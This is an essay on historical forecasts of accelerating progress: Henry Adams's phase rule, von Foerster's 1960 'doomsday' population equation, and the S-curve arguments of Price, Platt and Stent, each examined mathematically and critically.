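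Adams saw two difficulties with the comparison. First, when he mapped the course of thought from 1600 to 1900 onto the comet's path, humanity had already rounded the sun and should have been slowing down. He accepted this because he thought another fifty years would pass before anyone noticed. Second, the comet gained speed far too slowly. Adams wrote that society's force had "doubled ten times over" between 1800 and 1900, and that no law of material motion gave anything like that increase. Ten doublings is an inflated figure, but on his account of the comet's motion, even the six that coal can support would have ruled out the comparison. He decided that thought was less material than a comet and tried comparing it to electricity instead.

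Adams took from electricity what he called the law of squares, under which "the average motion of one phase is the square of that which precedes it". His example was the series 6, 36, 1,296, in which the last number stands for the Mechanical Phase. He called the next square, 1,679,616, "equivalent to a straight line to infinity".

Physicists have no such law. Electric force and gravity both fall with the square of the distance between two bodies, but neither law describes growth over time. Adams treats inverse squares, geometrical progression and repeated squaring as one rule, though they describe quite different curves. Repeated squaring also doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the result depends on the choice of unit. If Adams had chosen a unit ten times larger, his 6 would have become 0.6, the next two terms would have been 0.36 and 0.13, and his calculation would have shown thought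 slowing down.

### The sums that lead to 1921

Adams assumed that if speed rises by squares, the length of each phase in years must be the square root of the length of the phase before it. He set the Mechanical Phase at 300 years and squared that to get 90,000 years for the Religious Phase before it. He gave the Electric Phase 17.5 years, his rounding of the square root of 300, and ended it in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is a little over 4, so he ended the Ethereal Phase in 1921.

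He also tried a Mechanical Phase that lasted 400 years, until 2000. The next phase would then last 20 years, the square root of 400, and the final one about 4.5 years, the square root of 20, so thought would reach its limit in about 2025. Adams called the difference negligible. Since the end date had moved by more than a century, he meant the difference in the length of the final phase, which was about four years either way.

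Adams also suggested a third date, whose result is more awkward, but he did not work it out. He thought a physicist might end the Mechanical Phase in about 1870, when the dynamo came into use. The phase would then have lasted 270 years. The square root of 270 is 16.4 and the square root of that is about 4, so the whole sequence of phases would have ended by 1890, nineteen years before he wrote the essay. Whatever date a historian picks for the end of the Mechanical Phase, the rule adds between 20 and 25 years to it.

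The 90,000-year length of the Religious Phase is the part of the scheme that comes closest to being checked against outside evidence. Adams noted that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years since the beginning of human thought, so his figure was at least in keeping with the science of his day. But by the same rule, the preceding phase of instinct should have lasted 90,000 squared, or 8.1 billion years, and the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old.

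### The square root of three hundred years

Adams's rule gives different results depending on the unit of time, which is a more serious fault than any of its dates. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so measuring in months makes the Electric Phase last 60 months, or 5 years, instead of 17 years. The table applies the rule to the 300-year Mechanical Phase in five different units.

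| Unit | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 33 million years | 331 days | 18 days | December 1900 |
| Months | 1.08 million years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |

All five rows follow from the same history and the same rule. Historians naturally count in years, but a year is the time the Earth takes to go round the sun, and Adams gave no reason why the evolution of thought should depend on that. Counting in months would have put the limit of thought at a date before he finished the essay, while counting in centuries would have given a forecast that nobody could refute for another two hundred years.

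The series also doesn't end, even when measured in years. After 300, 17.3 and 4.2 come 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. Repeated square roots of any number above 1 approach 1 without reaching it, so Adams's rule predicts an endless run of phases that eventually each last slightly more than a year. Their total length is infinite, so the formula has no finite-time singularity. Adams ended the series at 1921 because he had run out of phases to name. He said that thought in terms of ether was only thought in terms of itself, and that he could conceive of nothing thinner.

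Using a ratio would solve the problem with units. Adams accepted 90,000 years for the Religious Phase and 300 years for the Mechanical Phase, so the second lasted 1/300 as long as the first in any unit. If each later phase also lasts 1/300 as long as the one before, the intervals have a finite sum and the series ends on a date. But the Electric Phase then lasts one year, the Ethereal Phase lasts about 29 hours, and history ends in the first days of January 1901. That date had already passed when Adams wrote down his law, so the consistent version of it fails with the durations he accepted.

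### What was supposed to happen at the end

Adams described two things that might follow the last phase. The current of thought might sink into mere consciousness and stop flowing, leaving "an indefinitely long stationary period" like the one the economist John Stuart Mill had foreseen. Or thought might go on to master the molecule, the atom and the electron, as it had mastered earth, air, fire and water, until people controlled "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". He thought the results might then be as surprising as the change of a worm into a butterfly.

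One of these is stagnation and the other is almost unlimited power, and Adams had no means of choosing between them. He also gave no test that a reader in 1917 or 1921 could use to tell whether a phase had ended. He recognized past changes by the alarm they caused, such as the Church's at Galileo and the physicists' at radium, but a historian can find an alarmed learned body in most decades. Physicists also gave up the ether, on which Adams had based the last phase he named. Einstein's work of 1905 had made it unnecessary for explaining how light travels before Adams began the essay, though few people knew it yet.

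### How seriously he meant it

In the essay, Adams offered his guesses "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left physicists to frame a proper formula. He had written in the *Education* that he cared no more for his dynamic theory of history than for the kinetic theory of gas.

Henry's brother Brooks recalled that Henry "dearly loved paradox" and liked to startle dinner guests with opinions he might not hold, but insisted that he had been intensely serious about his philosophy in his last years. Brooks was not a neutral witness, since he found the essays unanswerable and shared their gloom. He also showed the papers to Henry Bumstead, a Yale physicist who had studied under Gibbs, and became sure that they expressed his brother's thought accurately. This was a judgement about the editing and did not settle whether the physics was right.

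Adams's letters suggest that the conviction came first and the formulas later. Burich (1991), in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis*, quotes one from March 1900 in which Adams worked out that history had changed course every thirty years, in 1830, 1860 and 1890. He decided that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity". In November of that year, after hours in front of the dynamos at the Paris Exposition, he told the American Secretary of State, John Hay, that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up the speed. Adams does not mention Gibbs in either passage. He spent the following decade looking for a science that would fit his conviction.

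Historians disagree about Adams's purpose. William Jordy, in *Henry Adams: Scientific Historian* (1952), thought Adams was seeking a rigid law of decline. Burich argues almost the reverse. He thinks Adams used the new physics to show that history contains true breaks, after which events no longer depend on what came before, and that Adams welcomed this freedom. Burich also connects the change of phase with the mathematical singularity, though he concedes that Adams may not have understood the mathematics.

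This fits the letters of 1900 better than it fits the essay. If Adams thought the future did not depend on the past, he had little reason to use a formula that derives 1921 from 1600. In the chapter on acceleration, he says the law is as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics". He seems to have wanted a break that thought could not cross by any existing rule, but also a rule for predicting when it would come.

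Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, suggests reading Adams's science as poetry. He argues that the dynamo works as an image because it is a visible machine that produces an invisible force. By the same standard, he considers "The Rule of Phase" a failure, because its scientific apparatus obscures the metaphor and readers conclude only that Adams has abused physics. This reading is generous to the essay, but it gives up dates such as 1921, because a metaphor can't predict when something will happen.

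To compare Adams with his contemporaries, Hatch also surveyed popular American magazines from 1893 and 1900. He found hundreds of articles on electricity, most of which treated it as one more convenience. The inventor Nikola Tesla's thinking was much closer to Adams's. In a June 1900 article, Tesla described humanity as a mass urged on by a force, with an energy equal to half its mass times the square of its velocity. He proposed to raise that energy through better food, peace and harder work, and he saw no practical limit to it. Tesla and Adams applied much the same physics to much the same history in the same decade, yet Tesla expected a golden future and Adams expected disaster, which suggests that the physics did little to determine their forecasts.

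### The 1910 *Letter* and the running down of energy

Adams soon tried another branch of physics. In 1910 he printed *A Letter to American Teachers of History*, about the second law of thermodynamics, and sent it to his colleagues in the American Historical Association, hoping to provoke a reply. Energy never disappears, but every use of it leaves less in a form that can do further work. When a locomotive burns coal, all of the coal's energy still exists afterwards, but mostly as slightly warmer air, which can't power a train.

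If physicists were right that the universe was running down, Adams argued, historians could not go on teaching that society was advancing. Either living things, or at least human reason, were exempt from the law, which physicists would object to, or historians had to treat thought as another form of energy that would eventually run out. He asked the universities to settle the question between their departments, and thought this might take "another Newton".

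The *Letter* and the law of acceleration can both be true, because a society that burns fuel twice as fast each decade will exhaust a given stock sooner. But Adams had changed his mind about whether energy was limited. In the *Education* he had taken radium as proof that force was inexhaustible, and six years later he warned that the supply of useful energy could only shrink.

The second law of thermodynamics forbids a net loss of disorder only in a system that nothing enters or leaves, and the Earth constantly receives sunlight. The sun will eventually fail, but that is billions of years away, too distant to matter to a historian of the nineteenth century. Jordy, whom Hatch quotes, found a different flaw. Adams assumed that as the supply of energy fell, whatever people made with it must get worse, but the last gallon of fuel in a tank drives a car as well as the first.

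### Was it a technological singularity?

In *Philosophy and the Singularity*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart suggests that Adams was probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity. He thinks Adams was almost certainly the first either to write about history as a self-accelerating technological process or to draw it as a curve approaching a vertical line.

That last suggestion is too strong. Morgan had described human progress as essentially geometrical in 1877, with each invention helping people make the next, and Engels had said the same of science in 1844. The claim about the drawing is more plausible. Adams's figure shows a line running nearly flat through the Religious Phase, bending upward between about 1600 and 1900, and then climbing almost straight up. He said it ran off "to the infinite", although his numbers stay finite.

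Steinhart's version of *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* may make the scheme seem tidier than it does in the original. He found the 1909 prose almost unreadable a century later, so he paraphrased it and added section headings and tables. In the original, Adams surrounds the phases and the calculations that date them with many remarks about what a physicist might accept.

Whether Adams described a technological singularity depends on how the term is defined. He described technical power rising ever faster toward a date, and a qualitative change after it. He also thought that people within one phase could hardly foresee the next, as with his ape. If those ideas are enough to count as a singularity, Steinhart's case is good.

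Vinge's definition requires a greater-than-human intelligence that takes over driving progress. Adams describes no such intelligence, since his dynamos do not think. Samuel Butler has an earlier claim to this idea, and Steinhart himself lists him as a British writer who argued around 1870 that machines would become a form of life far superior to human beings. Adams did write of a new social mind and new mental powers, but he meant that people would need them to keep up with faster change, whereas in Vinge's account the better mind comes first and causes the faster change.

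## The 1960 equation that sent population to infinity in 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, published a paper with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, his colleagues in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Henry Adams had based his end date on the lengths of eras he had drawn up himself. They calculated theirs from the world's population, which others could at least try to count. They argued that human population growth feeds on itself strongly enough to reach a finite-time singularity.

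*Hominid evolution* (2010) credits von Foerster with noticing the pattern, but Taagepera (2014) points out in *A world population growth model* that André de Cailleux had already fitted a curve of the same type to world population in 1951.

### Coalitions against nature

Von Foerster and colleagues called births minus deaths per head productivity. In something close to paradise, with unlimited food and no dangers, it stays constant. If N is the number of people and a is their productivity, then

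dN/dt = aN,

and the population grows exponentially.

Outside paradise, productivity depends on the surroundings. The usual assumption was that crowding lowers it linearly, so that a = a₀ − a₁N. Growth then stops when N reaches a₀/a₁, the ceiling of the logistic curve. The authors accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate well. A larger population makes it easier for them to find a mate, but the added competition for food outweighs this advantage.

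They used game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation, to explain why they thought people were different. Animals that cannot communicate play a game with many sides, in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. People, however, can form coalitions. If enough of them do, the whole population begins to act like a single player whose only opponent is nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. For example, a thousand farmers can dig an irrigation canal that ten could not. On this view, productivity should rise with population. The paper mentioned the growth of cities and mass communication as evidence that people combine in this way.

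The weak point is the step from cooperation to population growth. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that productivity reflects the standard of living "in a sense". Better living conditions lower the death rate, but they need not raise the birth rate, and in 1960 the populations of many poor countries were growing faster than those of rich ones.

The argument also treats the whole world as one coalition, even in centuries when people in Peru and people in China had no contact. Taagepera, who developed a related model, replies that world population took about 1,000 years to double after the year 400, so major innovations only had to spread among the main population centres of Eurasia in much less time than that, which is a fairly modest requirement.

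### From the assumption to a date

To turn the idea into an equation, von Foerster and colleagues supposed that productivity rises as a power of the population:

a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. Putting this into the growth equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The next step is to collect the terms in N on one side and add up the growth between any date t and the date t₀ at which N becomes infinite. The result is

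kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t),

which rearranges to

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

The population depends only on the time left until t₀, which the paper calls "doomsday". Productivity equals k divided by the time left. If k is close to 1, halving the time left roughly doubles both the population and its percentage growth rate.

The model's assumption produces the singularity before any data are fitted. In the notation used earlier for growth curves, the exponent φ is 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for every positive k. Fitting the curve to different census figures can change the date of doomsday, but every curve in this family has one. A model in which productivity rose with population and then levelled off at some biological maximum could have matched the early figures just as well without ever reaching infinity.

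### Twenty-four estimates

Von Foerster and his colleagues searched the literature for estimates of world population, using sources such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and *The World Almanac*. They found 24 figures, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from one another. They left 1958 out of the calculations. They used world totals so that migration and local disasters would partly cancel out.

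They then fitted the curve by least squares, a method that chooses the constants so as to make the squared differences between curve and data as small as possible. It gave

- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009
- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years.

The typical gap between the curve and the estimates, measured as a root mean square, was about 7 percent.

At the start of 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this is 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives about 2.8 billion people. The growth rate is 0.99/66.87, or 1.5 percent a year.

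The paper also gives a general formula for the doubling time, (1 − 2^(−1/k)) multiplied by the time left. With k at 0.99, that is 0.503 of the time left, or about 34 years in 1960. But the next equation in the paper prints the multiplier as 0.445, which would give 30 years. The printed number must be a mistake, because it does not follow from the paper's own formula, but it does not affect the date of doomsday. The error persisted into 2026, when Shendruk gave a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960, which matches the misprint rather than the curve.

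The 1960 formula fits population estimates to within 7 percent over nearly two thousand years, but the fit's value as evidence depends on those estimates, which historians have since revised. The table compares the formula with averages of more recent estimates that Taagepera collected, in millions of people.

| Year | 1960 formula | Average of later estimates | Shortfall of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
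| 1 | 95 | 214 | 56% |
| 1000 | 187 | 281 | 33% |
| 1500 | 362 | 457 | 21% |
| 1800 | 833 | 941 | 11% |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,639 | 10% |
| 1950 | 2,432 | 2,526 | 4% |

The estimates of early population in circulation in 1960 must have been much lower than later ones. In *Future Of The Human Race*, a 1961 article about the theory for the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, the physicist Keay wrote that there were 338 acres of land per person at the time of Christ. That implies a world population of about 100 million, less than half the average of later estimates. The later estimates are also uncertain, ranging from 150 to 300 million for the year 1.

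The revised population estimates change the date of the infinity more than the general shape of the curve. Taagepera found that a curve of the same family fits the newer estimates from 400 to 1900 within about 5 percent at most dates, but it reaches infinity in 1980. The underlying difficulty is that many such curves, with quite different constants, can fit sparse, noisy data almost equally well, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) found in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. The 5.5 years in the 1960 paper therefore measures the uncertainty only if the estimates are sound and the curve is the right one.

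### Charlemagne's forecast

Von Foerster and colleagues gave another reason to trust the date. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the error was down to about ten years, and they needed to extend the record by only 4 percent.

Charlemagne had no estimate of world population, and scholars reconstructed the figures for his time many centuries later. The errors shrink mainly because doomsday gets closer. Charlemagne's 300-year error is about a quarter of the time that remained when he became emperor, and the ten-year error for 1960 is still about a seventh of the time that remained then.

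The 4 percent is also misleading because it counts only years, and over those years the curve climbs from under 3 billion people to infinity. The authors plotted their data on a chart with logarithmic scales for both population and time left, where the right choice of t₀ makes the curve a straight line. Each tenfold reduction in the time left takes up the same distance on this chart, so doomsday is infinitely far along the time axis.

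They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, though the estimates they cited put the age of the universe at only 24 billion years. They explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back. This was a fair limit, but they did not look equally hard for one in the future.

### "Squeezed to death"

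The paper's title put doomsday on Friday, 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, he supposedly chose the day as a joke. The date does match the fitted value of 2026.87, which falls in mid-November. But the stated uncertainty runs from 2021 to 2032, and no day in that range had much more support than another.

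Much of the paper's humour is aimed at optimists of the time, who held that food technology would keep up with population. Pessimists feared that it would not. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists in a deadpan tone. They reasoned that population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so people had evidently always found a way to feed themselves. They expected this to continue for at least three more generations, so that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death".

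Even the squeezing would come very late. The Earth has about 53 million square miles of land, so a year before doomsday the formula gives an average density of about 3,400 people per square mile, roughly five times that of Japan in 1960. It reaches one person per square metre only about eleven hours before the end.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" makes its serious proposal in its last part. It argues that people increasingly shape their own surroundings, so they need not wait for famine or disease to stop population growth. They could build a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady much as a thermostat holds temperature. The paper treats the population level as less important than keeping it constant, which requires births to equal deaths. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children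 per family. The paper mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as suggestions that others had made. It also mentions space travel, provided that the travellers were not allowed to return.

Keay considered sending people into space but rejected the idea. He quoted a calculation by Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist, that rockets would have to carry off 80,000 people a day to keep Earth's population constant. Under the 1960 formula, the figure was already about 113,000 a day.

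People who reported on the paper or knew von Foerster agree that he did not expect an infinite population. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he used the equation as an eye-catching way to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing it with him. Rocha writes that von Foerster wanted to show, in a tongue-in-cheek way, that a stationary model was hopeless and that humanity should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

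Rocha also finds a larger lesson in it, that past data cannot predict systems that adapt and regulate themselves. This lesson fits von Foerster's work in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. It is harder to find in the paper itself, because von Foerster and his coauthors saw no sign that people were trying to slow population growth and urged them to start.

### The letters in *Science*

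The paper was soon well known outside demography. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists three cartoons that referred to it by Walt Kelly, creator of the comic strip *Pogo*. *Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961, and the authors replied to both. J. S. Robertson, V. P. Bond and E. P. Cronkite wrote in March, as did W. E. Howland and M. Shinbrot, and the demographer Ansley Coale followed in June.

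According to Sciencing, Coale wrote that most demographers had taken the paper as a joke and that the theory could not withstand scrutiny. The authors answered that their equation was meant to show that fertility and mortality alone do not explain human population growth, though they might explain the growth of a fruit fly population. They added that Coale should ask a physicist for help if he was still confused.

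Despite the insult, the two sides disagreed about less than either suggested. The world's population can change only through births and deaths, as the first equation in the 1960 paper assumes, so cooperation has to affect one or the other. The two sides differed over whether a forecaster can predict future population from the total alone, without modelling births and deaths.

Demographers usually break a population down by age, region and stage of development. Johansen and Sornette, who like von Foerster worked with totals, defend their approach with an example from materials science. An engineer who studies each tiny crack in a stressed material may learn little about when the whole piece will break, because many cracks act together to cause the failure. Combining all the signals into one measure works better. The comparison is reasonable for a process driven by interaction, but a population's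 age structure contains information that the total lacks. Nearly all the women who will give birth in the next 15 years are already alive, so demographers can count them.

Keay's main objection also concerned age. He noted that the theory leaves out the 15 to 20 years between a person's birth and the birth of their children, and concluded that this lag would postpone doomsday slightly. In fact, the lag can remove the infinity altogether. Suppose growth today depends on how many people were alive 15 years ago. That number is finite, so the population can add only a finite number of people over the next 15 years, and the same is true of every 15 years after that. Growth could still be explosive, but the population would always be finite.

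Other critics pointed out that pregnancy takes nine months, which also rules out an infinite population but barely changes the timetable. If every female of any age gave birth every nine months and nobody died, the population could grow by about two-thirds of its size a year. The formula's growth rate does not exceed that until mid-2025, about 18 months before the predicted population becomes infinite. The delay before people become parents limits growth much more tightly.

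Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot returned to the argument in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", published in *Science* in April 1962. In demography, a projection is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, while a forecast is a prediction of what will happen. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection because population will approach infinity on the given date only "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. The subtitle would therefore not be false if the population were an ordinary size on 13 November 2026.

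The body of the paper is less careful and makes forecasts. It says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expresses considerable confidence in technology's ability to keep pace for three more generations. Its assumption that productivity rises with population could also be tested long before 2026, because it required the world's population growth rate to climb from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2 percent by 1977 and 4 percent by 2002.

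## Acceleration as a passing stage: Price, Platt and Stent

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a professor of the history of science at Yale, found growth in science as regular as any in the 1960 population paper and concluded that it was about to slow. He argued this in *Science Since Babylon* (1961) and *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In 1965 the biophysicist John Platt extended the argument to travel, weapons and communication. In 1969 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress would end because it was accelerating. All three agreed that change had sped up, but they thought they were living on the steep part of an S-curve that would level off.

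### What Price counted

Price began with physics papers in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, where he plotted the running total of entries in *Physics Abstracts* and found that it grew almost exactly exponentially between the world wars. He liked running totals because they smooth out yearly fluctuations. They also make a slowdown harder to see for some time, because the total keeps rising even when each year's output falls.

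Price went on to count scientists, journals and scientific societies. According to a 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, science doubled every 10 to 15 years by nearly every measure, or every 20 if he counted only very good work. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) traced the growth back to Newton's time and put the total increase at a little under a millionfold in nearly 300 years, or about 20 doublings of 15 years each. Doubling every 10 years would have produced a billionfold increase, so 15 years fits the whole period better.

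Engels had said that science grows in proportion to the knowledge it inherits, and Price tried to quantify this. He found that the average paper receives about one citation a year and a new paper cites about 12 others. A hundred existing papers should therefore lead to about eight new ones each year, or 8 percent growth.

This calculation is mostly arithmetic and explains little. Every reference in one paper is a citation of another, so if the literature grows by 8 percent a year and each new paper cites 12 others, the average paper must receive about one citation a year, whatever is causing the growth. If growth fell to 4 percent and new papers still cited 12 others, the average would fall to about half a citation. The figures are consistent with old science generating new science, but they don't show that it must keep doing so at the same rate.

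### The scientists who are alive now

Price's best-known claim is that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. The figure follows from steady growth. Suppose the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years, and each of them lives for 45 years after starting work. Forty-five years is three doublings, so 45 years ago the total was one-eighth of what it is today. All of those people have since died, and everyone who started later is still alive. The living therefore make up seven-eighths of the total, or 87.5 percent. In general,

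share alive = 1 − 2^(−L/T),

where L is the number of years a scientist lives after starting and T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 10 years the share is 96 percent, and with 20 years it is 79 percent.

The formula contains no date, so after a few generations of steady growth, a scientist in 1750 could have made the same boast as one in 1963. Price knew this, but the line became famous without the explanation. In their foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the sociologist Robert Merton and the information scientist Eugene Garfield remarked that people had quoted the line so often that new readers might think Price had borrowed it. They stressed that his main point was the levelling off. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, drew nearly the opposite lesson, that if science is growing exponentially, the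 upheavals of the past 200 years are only "the tip of the iceberg". That would be true if the growth continued, but the percentage is no evidence that it will.

The share of all scientists in history who are still alive would fall if growth stopped. Suppose that, after a long period of 15-year doublings, the number of new scientists each year stayed fixed. The living would make up 68 percent of the total after 45 years and 40 percent after 90. Only people born after the acceleration had ended would have a real reason to find their own percentage unusual.

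### Price's ceiling

In the early 1960s science employed about 2 percent of the American labour force, and research and development took about the same share of national output. Price observed that science had grown a hundredfold several times but could not do so again, because the country would then need two scientists for every "man, woman, child, and dog" and would have to spend twice as much money as it had. The size of the population and economy sets this limit from outside the growth curve, as the size of the bottle does in Bartlett's example. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, or 66 to 100 years at Price's rates, so he put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

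Price also argued that the trouble would come sooner. He estimated that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of the total. To get three times as many good scientists, a country would need nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. If research already takes 2 or 3 percent of national output, it would then cost between 1.6 and 2.4 times that output. At Price's doubling times, the number of scientists would grow ninefold in only about 30 to 50 years.

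Price thought the slowdown had already begun. He wrote that since about 1950, scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly below the old trend. He also thought the passage from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, however high the ceiling, and so expected a "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern 30 to 45 years after 1950.

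The arithmetic holds for a logistic curve if the passage runs from about a quarter of the ceiling to about three quarters. By then the percentage growth rate has fallen to roughly a quarter of its original value. But a forecaster has to know when the passage began, and a temporary dip below the trend looks much the same as the start of a plateau. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) later defended the general argument but dated the end of science's exponential expansion to about 1970, earlier than Price's range.

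Price expected science in developing countries to grow fast enough to keep world science doubling at its usual rate even as the leading countries slowed, a qualification many readers missed. Their growth would only delay the ceiling on world science, because those countries will eventually run short of people and money too.

### Platt's plateaus

Platt (1965), in *The Step to Man*, applied the S-curve well beyond science. He compared humanity to an adolescent, who grows fast for a few years and then stops growing, with most of his accomplishments still ahead. In field after field, he described the recent jump and what would prevent another.

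| Field | Recent increase, by Platt's estimate | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerators | 100,000-fold in energy in 35 years | Cost |
| Computers | About 100,000-fold in speed and capacity in 20 years | The speed of light |
| Bombs | A millionfold in power in about a decade | No military need for larger ones |
| Travel | From about 65 to 17,000 miles an hour in a century | Above that speed, a vehicle is in orbit |
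| Communication | Sight and sound sent around the world within two seconds | Little left to do but extend the networks |

The last column combines physical limits with a different claim, that further gains would matter less. Platt's best example is travel. Sailing around the world once took months, and by 1965 a jet could reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day. A rocket that made the trip in an hour would save at most 23 hours more. Platt concluded that no new vehicle could again change society as much as the railway, the car and the aeroplane had. His conclusion has held up well for passengers, who still fly at about 600 miles an hour, the supersonic Concorde having gone out of service in 2003.

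Platt's predictions about computers were much less successful. He reported that designers expected their machines to improve by another factor of 10 or 100, but apparently not by another 100,000 in the next 20 years. He also found it hard to see how even much more powerful computers could change people's lives as much as existing ones already had. He was writing before the personal computer and the internet. In 1993 Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* still described several decades of hardware progress as an "amazingly steady curve". Platt was right that signals cannot travel faster than light, but engineers kept shortening the distances between components.

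Platt's evidence on research spending was also shaky. He cited Price for the view that American spending was already slowing because it had begun to "exhaust its nutrient", like a colony of bacteria. The month Platt's article appeared, the British crystallographers John Bernal and Alan Mackay gave a lecture in Warsaw, which they published as *Towards a Science of Science* (1966). They put American research and development at 3.2 percent of national output and said that it had grown by 13 percent a year for 13 years. At that pace it would have equalled the whole of 1965's output by 1993. Bernal and Mackay agreed with Price that the trend couldn't last much longer, and they quoted Henry Adams as an early observer of the acceleration. But their figures don't show that growth in spending had already begun to slow.

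Research funding that is a fixed share of national output levels off only if the economy does. Platt thought the share would settle at around 3 percent. If the economy grows by 3.5 percent a year, 3 percent of it doubles every 20 years. This is still exponential growth, only somewhat slower than the 15-year doubling Price had found.

Platt had a separate argument for why the steep part of the curve had to be short. He wrote that some people put the "half-life" of humanity under repeated nuclear crises at 10 to 20 years. With a half-life of 20 years, the chance of surviving a century is 1 in 32. Either a war would soon end the period of rapid change, or governments would agree on controls and the danger would fall. Platt admitted that nobody could test the estimate. His reasoning doesn't imply that other kinds of change would slow, since a world with good arms control could keep inventing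 things as fast as before.

Platt concluded from these arguments that his contemporaries might be living through the fastest change in human evolution, "either past or to come". This would be true if many important S-curves reached their midpoints at about the same time. He thought this timing was no coincidence, because advances in power, communication and control support one another. He expected that humanity, if it survived, would reach a calmer world in 30 or 40 years, with far more old people and far fewer children.

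But he exempted two fields from the slowdown, scientific knowledge and biological technology, which he thought would keep developing indefinitely. He expected people eventually to redesign their own bodies and develop the full potential of the brain. This is a large exception, because a society that is rebuilding its members' brains may not stay calm for long.

### Stent's golden age

Price and Platt looked for limits mainly in money, physics and the size of the planet, while Stent, who taught at Berkeley, looked for them in human motives. His book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) is subtitled "A View of the End of Progress". In a review, the Caltech chemist Richard Dickerson described it as really two independent books.

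The first four chapters recount the history of molecular genetics, to which Stent had contributed. In the Classic Period the gene was an abstract idea. In the Romantic Period even physicists wondered whether the known laws of nature were enough to explain it. The Dogmatic Period began with James Watson and Francis Crick's work on DNA, which showed that ordinary chemistry was enough. Stent believed that his field had answered its great questions and had mostly details left, which meant that it had gone through its whole S-curve within his own career.

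The rest of the book applies this pattern to civilization. Stent defined progress as people's growing power over the world around them. He thought it depended on a strong wish for such power, which he called Faustian after the scholar of German legend. He took from Henry Adams the idea that progress accelerates by feeding on itself. Adams had left two endings open, and Stent chose the long stationary period, which he expected to be pleasant.

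Stent reasoned that progress brings security, and that people who grow up secure have less reason to strive. While progress was slow, each generation still knew hardship and raised its children to struggle against it. Once progress became fast enough to make a whole society comfortable within a generation or two, children would grow up without that drive. Acceleration therefore hastens the end of progress by bringing comfort sooner. Stent saw the first signs of this in the beatniks and hippies of San Francisco. He found a precedent in Polynesia, where he believed the descendants of daring navigators had settled into a life of ease.

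Stent thought that art and science would each decline for internal reasons. Artists had abandoned one rule after another until audiences could hardly tell what a work was meant to convey. Some sciences, like geography, have a limited subject and can be finished. Others, like physics, have no obvious end, but their questions become too expensive to pursue or too remote for people to grasp or care about.

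Stent's argument about motives is the most original part of his book, but a few thousand hippies are weak evidence of what most people will want. Progress also may not depend on most people. Price estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, about 1,000 of them write half of the papers. Research might therefore continue even if nearly everyone lost interest in striving, provided they were still willing to fund it.

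### When a new curve starts

The obvious objection to all three writers is that a new technology can start a new curve when an old one flattens. Hart had already described such a chain of surges, which speeds up overall if each surge is shorter than the last. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* suggests that a long historical phase might contain about six S-shaped transitions, each about three times as fast as the one before. If the first took 300 years, the second would take about 100 and the third about 33, and all six would take about 450 years.

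In 1973, four years after Stent's book came out, biologists in his own field learned to cut DNA from one organism and copy it inside another. This gave genetics tools and questions that his account of a nearly finished science had not included.

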